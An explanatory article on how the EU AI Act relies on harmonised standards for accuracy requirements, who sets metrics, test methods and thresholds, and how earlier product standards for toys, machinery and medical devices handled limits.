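# How AI evaluation methods become European harmonised standards, and who decides their thresholds

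## How European product law uses standards

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It prohibits a few practices and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for hiring, education and credit scoring as well as AI inside some medical devices and lifts. Those duties are broad, so the Act relies on harmonised standards for the engineering detail. These are documents that private standards organisations write, at the request of the European Commission (the EU's executive), to support an EU law. Makers of toys, machines and radios have worked under this arrangement for decades.

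Article 15 of the Act requires software that ranks job applicants to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, gives no number. The firm selling the software must declare its accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Neither duty does much to settle which metric is right or what score is high enough. For example, the firm might report that its ten top-ranked candidates overlap with a recruiter's top ten 80 percent of the time. Recruiters also misjudge people, so agreement with them may be the wrong measure, and even if it is the right one, 80 percent may not be enough. Someone has to decide both points before the firm can know whether it may sell the software.

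### Broad law, detailed standards

European legislators adopted the New Approach to product rules in 1985 and have largely followed it since. Under it, a law contains only "essential requirements", the broad results that a product must achieve, and European standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission described the arrangement in those terms in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into the AI standards. The arrangement is attractive because parliaments are slow and know little about product testing, while a standards committee can revise a test without changing the law.

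In 2008 the EU reworked the system into the New Legislative Framework. According to KAN's *Blue Guide updated*, the framework now covers the laws that grew out of the New Approach. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four employees of Germany's national accreditation body, describes the framework's two main parts. Under Regulation 765/2008, private bodies assess products, and a single public accreditation body in each country assesses those private bodies. Decision 768/2008 is a template for product laws, with common definitions, common duties for companies and eight assessment procedures, labelled A to H. Legislators choose from these procedures when they write a law on, for example, lifts or pressure equipment.

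The Commission built the AI Act on this template largely because AI ends up inside products that other laws already regulate, and it wanted to spare manufacturers two separate rounds of checks. The hiring software shows how far the template has had to be extended, because a bad ranking harms a person's chances and rights rather than causing physical injury as a bad lift can. Fundamental rights are among the things the AI Act's essential requirements (Articles 9 to 15) exist to protect.

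The presumption of conformity links a standard to the law. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Lawyers call this publication "citation". Article 40 of the AI Act, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Each cited standard has an annex that shows this coverage by matching its clauses to the articles of the Act.

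That limit already affects the first standard written for the Act, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) introduced it, and the standard's reference appeared in the Official Journal that October, on the 14th according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to organise, document and check its work. A vendor of hiring software could therefore follow it fully and gain no presumption about the accuracy of its rankings.

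### What a firm gains, and what it must show otherwise

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but using one puts a firm in a better position in a dispute. In its published answers on AI standardisation, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a product must prove that it does not conform. If an inspector questions the ranking software, a firm that followed a cited accuracy standard can show how it met each clause. The inspector can then rebut the presumption only by showing that the system still falls short of the law.

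A firm that does not follow a harmonised standard must show in its technical documentation that its system meets the essential requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps this duty. For the ranking software, the firm would have to explain why it chose its metric, why its test data resemble the applicants the software will rank, and why the resulting score is good enough for decisions about people's jobs. Departing from the standard may be sensible for an unusual product, since a standard written for the common case could fit it badly. But the firm cannot know in advance which explanations an authority will accept, and if there is a cited standard, the authority will probably judge other solutions against it.

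The rule is stricter for common specifications, which are technical requirements the Commission may adopt itself when suitable standards are missing. Following them gives the same presumption, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page.

### Who does what

The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision that asks for standards and specifies what they must cover. Once the standards are written, it decides whether to cite them. It sent its AI request to CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. Both are private, and they are two of the three organisations that EU law recognises for this work. The third, ETSI, deals mainly with telecommunications. The Commission describes standardisation as "a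 private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based".

The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, and experts who want to help write a European standard apply through one of them. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, where experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the standards. The request lists ten areas for them to cover, including accuracy, robustness, risk management, data quality and human oversight.

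Among businesses, the AI Act focuses mainly on the provider, the person or company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. In the hiring example, the provider is the software firm. The employer that buys the software is a deployer and has different duties.

Two kinds of body check the provider's work. Notified bodies, which are appointed by a national authority, assess products before sale when the law requires an outside assessment. They are usually private and work under contract to the providers whose systems they assess. Jacobs and colleagues report that several legal scholars have criticised this arrangement. Market surveillance authorities are public and police products already on the market. They are usually national, with some exceptions. For example, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission,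 supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as it would if OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on one of its GPT models.

### Who checks the system before it is sold

For the ranking software, the answer is the firm that made it. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and for seven of them, employment included, the European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes "internal control", which is self-assessment. (A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task, and doesn't materially influence the decision, can fall outside the high-risk class altogether. A ranking that determines who gets an interview would struggle to qualify.)

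According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the essential requirements, and verifies that the design process and plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. No notified body takes part, whether or not the provider has followed a standard. The hiring firm can therefore assess itself without a standard, but it needs one to know what to assess against and to have the presumption of conformity if an authority later questions its assessment.

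Biometrics, the remaining area in Annex III, is different because the use of standards affects who assesses the system. A provider of a face recognition system may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If it has applied only part of a standard, or if no standards or common specifications exist, it must go to a notified body, which examines both its quality management and its technical documentation. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, outside assessment is compulsory for the restricted part. When the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. The Commission may also extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, such as hiring, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there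 are enough competent notified bodies.

AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure of the law on that product, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment. Such a system is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product, and only if the product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside body if it has applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council clarified in the 2026 amendment that a manufacturer keeps this option when the product contains AI, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

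Jacobs and colleagues find two weaknesses in this borrowing from product law. First, the classification adopts each product law's existing view of what is dangerous, so a product that needed no outside check before AI was added generally stays out of the high-risk class, even if the AI makes it riskier. Their most striking example is custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A mistake in it could kill a patient, yet the medical device rules exempt most custom-made devices from third-party assessment. Second, many of the product procedures include no audit of the manufacturer's quality management. A week after their article appeared, the Official Journal published the amendment, which adds an assessment of quality management to the product route. This addresses the second weakness on paper but leaves the first in place.

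The amendment has since moved machinery out of this route and under its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery regulation has its own AI standards, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards also has the presumption of conformity under the machinery regulation.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (those in the Annex III areas, such as hiring and biometrics) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

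In the recitals, the part of an EU law where legislators explain their grounds, the European Parliament and Council give as reasons the delayed availability of standards, common specifications and guidance, and the slow appointment of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC received their request in May 2023 and missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. At the time of that update, only the quality management standard had been cited, and the rest were still in development.

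In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply six or twelve months after it had confirmed, by a formal decision, that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, records that Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that the proposal also set a latest possible date, which for stand-alone systems was 2 December 2027. That became the fixed date for those systems.

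Each version has a cost. Under the Commission's, slow work in a standards committee would have held up the law. Fixed dates remove that link, at the risk that firms face a duty before anyone has specified how to meet it. A transitional rule softens the risk for firms already in business: if a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the date, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements for as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

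A firm that launches new ranking software after 2 December 2027 gets no such relief. If the Commission has neither cited an accuracy standard nor adopted common specifications by then, the firm must still reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and must itself determine and defend that level. A vendor of face recognition in the same position would have to bring in a notified body, which would also have no cited standard to measure against.

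## How a metric, a test method and a threshold differ

The hiring firm's claim that its software agrees with a recruiter 80 percent of the time depends on several choices. The firm wants to assess how well the software finds suitable applicants. Nobody can observe that directly, so the firm chooses a metric, which is the quantity it will measure. Here, the metric is the overlap between the software's top ten applicants and the recruiter's. The test method is the procedure for measuring it, including how many vacancies the test covers and whether the recruiter sees the software's ranking first. The test data are the applications that the software and the recruiter rank. The threshold is the score the software must reach to pass, perhaps 75 percent. The declared level is the score the firm gives in its instructions for use, here 80 percent.

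Most of these choices can change the result while the software stays the same. A recruiter who sees the software's list first will probably agree with it more often, so a careless test method gives a higher score. Testing on easy vacancies would also raise the score. An employer can learn from the declared level what performance to expect, but not whether that performance is good enough.

The choice of metric can matter more than any of this. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is rare. If 2 people in 1,000 have it, an app that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, but its recall, the share of real cancers it finds, is zero. A developer can raise recall by making the app flag more moles, but then precision, the share of flagged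 moles that are cancers, falls, and more healthy people wait anxiously to see a dermatologist. Someone has to decide how many needless referrals to accept for each cancer found, because no test can determine that number.

Test data raise a similar problem. Developers usually try to give the test set the same mix of, for example, sexes and ethnic groups as the full dataset. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a small dataset can match the proportions of each sex and each ethnic group and still contain too few black women to show how the system works for them.

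A human doctor seems a natural benchmark for the threshold, though the developer must choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. The threshold also depends on the system's role. An app that replaces a specialist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform the specialist, while one that only adds to a family doctor's judgment could be useful even if it performs less well.

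### Three kinds of clause

A standard can fix the metric, the test method and the threshold, or only some of them. A fixed-number clause states the threshold, for example "the system shall wrongly reject no more than 3 percent of genuine users". The clause also needs a defined metric and test method, because otherwise two laboratories can both test the same product correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

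The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity-check technology, uses clauses like this. The revision history in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) records a 3 percent limit on wrong rejections in an April 2017 draft. That August the drafters added a minimum of 245 test subjects and an 80 percent confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the measured rate is.

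A fixed-method clause prescribes the metric and the test method but sets no threshold. The provider runs the test and declares the result, and buyers or authorities decide whether it is good enough.

A process clause lets the provider choose both the metric and the threshold but regulates how it chooses them. The clause might require the provider to identify who could be harmed, pick metrics that capture those harms, set its threshold before testing and record its reasons. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, existing international standards on software testing and machine-learning evaluation tend to take this approach, giving procedural guidance but little detail on acceptable performance.

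An inspector can repeat the test under either a fixed-number or a fixed-method clause, comparing the result with the limit in the first case and with what the firm declared in the second. Under a process clause, the inspector mostly reads the firm's file and judges its reasoning, which takes more expertise and leaves more room for argument.

Clauses can also combine these approaches. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a proposal for automating compliance checks on generative AI, calculates the required pass rate as follows:

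$$\tau_{\text{deploy}} = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the level the provider claims in its technical documentation and $\delta$ is the largest drop it declares tolerable. The floor, $\tau_{\text{floor}}$, comes from a published benchmark or, once there is one, a harmonised standard. Suppose the floor is 90 percent. A provider that claims 97 percent and tolerates a drop of 2 points must reach 95 percent. One that claims 91 percent and tolerates a drop of 5 points must reach 90 percent, because 86 percent would be below the floor. The formula makes the provider's choices visible, but it also gives a cautious firm a reason to claim less, since a lower claim means a lower threshold. Only the floor then prevents the threshold from being set too low, and the floor has to come from outside the formula. The paper acknowledges this,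 describing the subjectivity as "made auditable, not eliminated".

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

The AI Act sets no numerical accuracy thresholds, but Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. That sentence doesn't specify who defines them. In practice the provider does, because it must run the risk management system that the article describes.

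Because Article 9 requires thresholds to be "prior defined", a firm isn't allowed to measure an error rate of 2.9 percent and then set a limit of 3 percent, which wouldn't test the system against anything. However, the article doesn't require the firm to lodge its threshold with anyone before the test, so an inspector would have to rely on the firm's own dated records.

"Probabilistic" is harder to interpret. It may mean only that the threshold is a rate, such as 3 errors in 100. Or it may mean that the firm must also show, with some stated confidence, that the true rate lies below the limit. The Act does not define the term, and the same system can pass a test under one reading and fail it under the other. Article 9 also requires that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but gives no criterion for judging it.

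Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy, while Article 15(2) concerns how to measure it. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, which could lead to common test methods, but Article 15(2) doesn't oblige it to set a pass mark or produce a benchmark itself. In early 2026 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

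Paragraph 3 is the duty to declare. A firm that truthfully declares a terrible score complies with paragraph 3 and still breaches paragraph 1.

Article 13, which lists what the instructions for use must contain, blurs this distinction. It refers to a level of accuracy that the provider has tested the system against and that "can be expected". The first description suggests a threshold, and the second suggests a result. A firm that sets itself a limit of 3 percent wrong rejections and measures 2 percent could plausibly declare either figure, so an employer comparing two products would need to know which one each vendor had used.

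None of this changed in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows no changes to the testing rule in Article 9 or the first three paragraphs of Article 15. The amendment does affect how systems can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Recital 19 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system meeting the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products can also count as meeting those requirements.

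The two articles therefore mainly require a process, though they also require an appropriate outcome. They do not stop a standard from specifying a number.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) contains the instructions to the standards committees. Section 2.6 calls for specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy metrics and levels, and to validate their effectiveness. If providers select the levels, this is a request for a process clause. Measuring "reliably" also requires some rules on method.

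A later sentence says that, "where justified", the standards must also establish "tools and metrics to measure accuracy against suitably defined levels", specific to certain AI systems and their purpose. The standards could therefore fix methods and even numbers. But the Commission does not say who judges whether these are justified, or who defines the levels. A committee could use this sentence to set a limit for, say, face verification, or it could decide that nothing specific is justified and set requirements only for the process.

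The general part of the request also supports both fixed requirements and flexibility. It calls for "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, which favours numbers and fixed tests. But it also states that standards cannot always consider each intended purpose, and that they should cover at least a range of technical options for the manufacturer to choose from.

Section 2.6 describes the accuracy specifications as supporting Article 15(3), the duty to declare, but it also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which is the wording of Article 15(1). A committee could write a standard that thoroughly covers how to select metrics, measure accuracy and declare the results, but barely addresses how good those results must be. Since the presumption of conformity extends only to what the standard covers, a provider might then have no presumption on the most important point, whether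 its system is accurate enough.

The request also defines two terms that limit what a committee can do. It defines "accuracy" as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". The Commission contrasts this with "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers, which it treats as only one of several possible metrics. Under this definition, the melanoma app is not accurate merely because it is right 99.8 percent of the time. The definition also seems to leave out whether the task was sensible, which many people would want to know. Software designed to imitate recruiters would be accurate in this sense if it imitated them perfectly, even if the recruiters were biased. The Commission partly compensates by telling the committees to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when they write the accuracy rules.

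Article 8 requires providers to take the "state of the art" into account when they meet the Act's requirements, so it bears on what level is appropriate. The Commission defines it as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time". It must rest on consolidated findings and count as good practice. It does not necessarily include the latest research while that is still experimental or immature, so a record score in a new paper does not automatically become the legal minimum. The performance of the average product on sale does not automatically become the minimum either, since common practice can differ greatly from good practice.

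This works better for lifts than for AI. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that many AI techniques move from research labs into products very quickly. The products may have changed by the time engineers agree on good practice.

The brief gives the clearest account of what the Commission's JRC experts expected from an accuracy standard. They write that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and should mainly aim to set general requirements ensuring that the provider's chosen metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". These requirements would govern the process of choosing, but they would still be demanding. The experts also warn that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and say that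 the requirements should spell out the criteria and priorities for choosing.

### One test, several verdicts

Even after someone sets a limit, much is left to decide, as an invented example shows. A company sells face-verification software that compares a selfie with a passport photo. (The AI Act keeps systems that only confirm a claimed identity out of its high-risk biometrics category, but the arithmetic would be the same for a high-risk system.) The software may wrongly reject at most 3 percent of genuine users. In a test on 1,000 genuine users, it wrongly rejects 20, or 2 percent, so it seems to pass.

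Another 1,000 people would probably give a slightly different figure, however. Statisticians express this uncertainty with an interval around the estimate. One common version, the Wilson interval, is:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of people tested, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If the company repeated the test many times with different random samples, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 20 rejections in 1,000, the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. If the rule requires the upper end to be below 3 percent, the software fails.

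Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 users are over 70, and the software wrongly rejects 5 of them. Their measured rate is 5 percent, which fails the 3 percent threshold. But the interval for this subgroup is wide, from about 2.2 to 11.2 percent, so the company cannot show that the true rate for older users is below 3 percent, and an authority cannot show that it is above. Whether the software passes then depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

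Small changes to the rules keep reversing the outcome:

| What the rule compares with the 3% limit | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate, 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% | Pass |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 3.1% | Fail |
| Upper end of an 80% interval | 2.7% | Pass |
| Upper end of the 95% interval, same rate in 2,000 people | 2.7% | Pass |
| Rate among users over 70, 5 of 100 | 5.0% | Fail |
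| Rate among users over 60, 8 of 300 | 2.7% | Pass |
| Overall rate if half of all real users are over 70 | 3.3% | Fail |

The row for users over 60 adds 200 people in their sixties, 3 of whom the software rejected. The software is the same, but the wider age band hides the problem. The last row keeps the measured rates and only reweights the groups, to match a product that mostly older people will use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends this when the test cases do not reflect the mix of situations the system will encounter.

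Sample size can decide the result before the test begins. With only 100 people in a subgroup, a product that makes no wrong rejections still gets an interval whose upper end is 3.7 percent. A rule that every subgroup's upper end must lie below 3 percent would therefore fail every product tested on groups of 100, however good. With 125 people, a product with no wrong rejections would just pass. If the authority instead had to prove a failure, a provider would prefer small groups, because they make failure harder to prove.

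The rejection rate also depends on what counts as a rejection. FIDO's definition of a verification "transaction" allows more than one attempt. If the software rejects 50 of 1,000 people at first and 30 of them succeed on a second try, the rate is 5 percent for first attempts and 2 percent for transactions. Software could meet a limit on wrong rejections alone by accepting everyone, including impostors, so a sensible standard also limits wrong acceptances.

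So whoever picks the statistic, the sample size and the groups decides the result as much as whoever picks 3 percent. Outsiders will notice and argue about the 3 percent, while the rest is likely to sit in an annex on test procedure. Readers can easily miss such details, as FIDO's programme for face verification shows. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*, a trade-press report, describes at least 10,000 test verifications and an assessment of accuracy across skin tones, ages and genders. However, the FIDO Alliance revision history lists evaluating differences between demographic groups as optional.

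Even good rates for every group don't show which individuals bear the errors. Developers can usually build many models that have similar overall accuracy but disagree about particular people. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this disagreement with a "conflict ratio", which is the share of such models in the minority when each judges the same person. The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. For a job applicant with a ratio of 0.5, the result depended on which of the equally good models the firm chose, so it was in effect decided by chance.

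Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that reporting such conflicts would help providers meet their duty to document accuracy for "specific persons". This may read too much into Article 13, which requires that documentation only "when appropriate" and for "specific persons or groups of persons". A provider that reports results by group therefore has a good case that it has done enough. The underlying point still holds, because a system can meet a threshold on an average and be unreliable for a particular person.

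### Should a horizontal standard contain numbers?

A horizontal standard applies across sectors, from hiring to medical devices. Comparability, the first argument for putting numbers in such a standard, is a good reason to standardise tests but a weak reason to standardise thresholds. If each vendor chooses its own metric and test, one vendor's 2 percent may be worse than another's 4 percent, and buyers cannot tell. A clause that fixes the method would solve most of this problem without a pass mark, provided that all vendors count the same errors on comparable people.

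Enforceability is a better argument. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that the AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without quantifying it. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool then computes an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. Anyone can repeat the test against the same published figures and confirm or refute the certificate. This separates the value judgment from the measurement, so a firm can no longer hide a lax standard in a technical report.

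Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion working hours. The comparison is less helpful than it looks. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a formula for the number of random test cases needed to estimate a failure rate:

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z}{d}\right)^2 \hat p$$

Here $\hat p$ is the expected failure rate and $d$ is the tolerated error in the estimate. Suppose the true rate is half the limit, and the estimate must be precise enough to distinguish the two. At 95 percent confidence, a limit of 3 percent then takes about 260 cases, a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 77,000, and a limit of one in a billion takes 7.7 billion. Testing alone cannot support a limit that strict. Aviation pairs its numerical limit with process clauses, which set detailed rules for how engineers develop and document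 the software.

Levy and Perl's tool needs fewer samples because it assumes that certain scores inside the test follow a bell curve, which they acknowledge is not true for every system. It measures robustness to small random changes in the input, which is different from accuracy.

Under their proposal, the authority would fix a probability for a defined range of inputs, which means setting limits one use at a time. This supports having a public body set many specific limits, but does not really support putting a number in a horizontal standard.

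The main argument against putting numbers in standards is that high-risk uses differ so much that, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude, "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work". This is convincing against a single limit for all uses, because a rate of wrong rejections that merely annoys people unlocking a phone would be intolerable if each rejection cost someone a benefit payment. Frohnapfel and colleagues add that a standard sorts products into compliant and non-compliant, while protecting fundamental rights usually requires weighing the circumstances of the case.

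It is still possible to set a number for a narrow use, as FIDO did for biometric checks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific standards would settle the hard value questions, partly because European standard-setters usually avoid them. That is a reasonable forecast of how committees will behave, but it doesn't prove that setting a threshold is impossible. The request's "where justified" sentence allows this kind of limit.

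Thresholds can also become outdated. FIDO loosened its limit on wrong rejections from 3 percent in the 2017 draft to 5 percent in August 2020. It has also changed its limits on how often an impostor can fool the system with a fake, such as a mask, several times. FIDO's document requires periodic review, and an industry body can revise its limits fairly quickly. A revised European harmonised standard must go back through its committees and then be cited again, so an outdated limit could stay in force for years, either too lax to protect people or too strict for products they need.

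A process clause avoids this problem because what counts as "appropriate in light of current good practice" changes as practice changes. But each provider must work out what current good practice is, and has an obvious interest in concluding that its own product already meets it.

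## Who set the limits in earlier product standards

Older product laws differ in who sets the limits. EU legislators set the limit for lead in toys. For a machine's safety controls, the manufacturer picks one of five classes from a standard. Makers of medical devices write their own criteria for acceptable risk. For internet-connected radio equipment, a standards committee wrote the requirements, and the Commission refused to accept parts of them.

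### Lead in toys

A toy sold in the EU may release at most 2.0 milligrams of lead per kilogram of dry or pliable material. The limit is 0.5 for liquid or sticky material and 23 for material scraped off a surface, such as paint. The limits differ because a child would probably swallow different amounts of each material. All three are written into law in the 2009 toy safety directive, and *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, which replaces the directive from 1 August 2030, keeps them unchanged.

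*Council Directive (EU) 2017/738*, which the member states' ministers adopted in 2017, explains how the lead limits for toys were set. A Dutch public health institute derived the earlier limit for dry material, 13.5 milligrams per kilogram, in 2008 from a tolerable daily intake of 3.6 micrograms of lead per kilogram of body weight. Children also take in lead from other sources, so scientific advisers recommended that toys contribute at most 10 percent of that intake. Legislators halved the share to 5 percent because lead is particularly toxic.

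The European Food Safety Authority then concluded that no level of lead is free of harm, so there was no tolerable intake left to take 5 percent of. It proposed a different reference point, a cautious estimate of the daily intake that costs a child one IQ point, which is 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The Council kept the 5 percent share and the rest of the method, so the limit should have fallen in proportion:

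$$13.5 \times \frac{0.5}{3.6} \approx 1.9$$

The Council adopted 2.0.

Toxicologists could estimate the dose of lead that lowers IQ by one point, but they could not show that one point was the right reference, or that toys should be allowed a twentieth of that dose. European children already had average blood lead levels up to four times higher than the highest tolerable level, so one could reasonably have argued that toys should add none. The factual estimates were also disputed. In 2015 the Dutch institute published a correction saying that the amounts of toy material it had assumed a child swallows per day should have been amounts per week. This change would have allowed about seven times as much lead. An EU scientific committee disagreed with the correction, and the Council kept the daily amounts.

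Because the limit was in the law, changing it took a political decision. The Commission drafted a stricter limit, but on 14 January 2015 the Toy Safety Committee, which represents the member states, did not deliver an opinion on it, according to the Council of the European Union. The proposal therefore went to the Council, and the new limit applied from 28 October 2018. The European Commission's *The Toy Safety Directive 2009/48/EC* lists other revised limits, for chromium VI in 2018 and aluminium in 2019.

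The new regulation should make the limits easier to change. The Commission can amend them by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission must also ask the European Chemicals Agency whether the limits for lead and three other metals are still safe.

The test for measuring the lead comes from EN 71-3, a CEN standard, rather than from the law. Karaś and Frankowski (2018) describe it in *Analysis of Hazardous Elements in Children Toys*. The laboratory treats a sample with weak hydrochloric acid, to imitate what happens when a child swallows a piece, and measures what dissolves. They tested toys from shops in Poznań this way, and also broke down samples with a much stronger mixture to find their total metal content. The second treatment gave much higher values because weak acid leaves much of the metal bound in the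 material. The same toy could therefore meet a limit of 2.0 on the EN 71-3 test and fail that limit on total content.

CEN has no power over the limit, but it can affect which toys pass by changing the test. STC's *Toy Safety Standard EN 71-3:2019+A2:2024*, a testing company's summary, reports that a recent amendment dropped a step for removing wax from samples because the step affected how well laboratories could reproduce each other's results. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2519* (2025) gave the amended standard legal effect in December 2025 but kept the previous edition valid until June 2027, so two slightly different tests apply to the same limit for 18 months.

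Even for toys, legislators set numerical limits for only some dangers. The 2025 regulation caps the voltage of electric toys at 24 volts, but for magnets it requires only that their size and strength present no risk of perforating or blocking the intestines, so someone else has to turn that requirement into a measurable limit.

### Failure rates in machines

A factory press may have a guard that stops the machine when a worker opens it. EN ISO 13849-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) developed with CEN, covers the parts of the control system behind such safety functions, including the software. The standard sorts safety functions into five "performance levels", from a to e, according to how often they fail dangerously. Level d means between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, or between 0.4 and 4 a year across 1,000 presses that each run for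 4,000 hours a year. A failure would injure someone only if a worker also reached into the press at the wrong moment.

The machinery directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, contains no such figures. According to NewTec, an engineering consultancy, the directive requires a risk assessment for each machine, which the manufacturer uses to determine the level each safety function needs. ISO (2023) states that the standard does not specify which level a particular application requires.

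*Determination of Required Performance Level (PLr)*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer SICK, lists three judgments the designer makes: whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid it. For a press that can crush a hand and that a worker loads all day, the standard's chart gives level d if the worker could pull away under some conditions. If the worker could hardly ever pull away, the chart gives level e, which allows only a tenth as many failures. The person who makes this judgment usually works for the company that pays for the extra safety. ISO acknowledges that any method of estimating risk will give varying results because the criteria are subjective.

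A standards committee can remove this discretion for a particular kind of machine by writing a "type-C" standard, which covers one machine or group of machines. In it, people who know the machine can specify the required level on the common scale set by a general standard such as EN ISO 13849-1. The type-C standard's provisions take precedence over the general standard's for machines built to it.

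As with flight controls, testing alone cannot confirm rates this low, so engineers calculate them from component reliability data, the system's structure and its ability to detect its own faults. This works for relays and valves, which wear out at fairly predictable rates, but not for software errors, so the standard adds clauses on how engineers must specify, write and test the code.

### Acceptable risk in medical devices

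EN ISO 14971 prescribes a sequence of steps but sets no limits or classes. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, reduces the risk, and compares what remains with criteria in its own risk management plan. The 2007 international text stated that the decision on acceptable risk "is left to the manufacturer".

In 2011 the European Commission raised a concern about the annexes that linked ISO 14971 to EU law and supported the presumption of conformity. According to *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), from BSI, the British national standards body, CEN then published a new edition that revised the foreword and annexes but left the core text unchanged. Manufacturers around the world used the same international text, and CEN could explain where it fell short of EU law without rewriting it.

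The annexes in CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012) list seven "content deviations", points on which the standard departs from the EU's medical device directives or might seem to. The most important concerns the threshold for acceptable risk. The standard seemed to let manufacturers set this threshold themselves and weigh only the risks above it against the device's benefits. The directives required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible and weigh them all together against the benefits. CEN concluded that manufacturers must do both before applying their own acceptability criteria.

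The standard also deviated from the directives on cost. It mentioned reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows some weighing of cost, but CEN's annex states that the directives left no room for economic considerations. Under the annex, manufacturers also may not disregard negligible risks or count a warning in the instructions as a reduction of risk.

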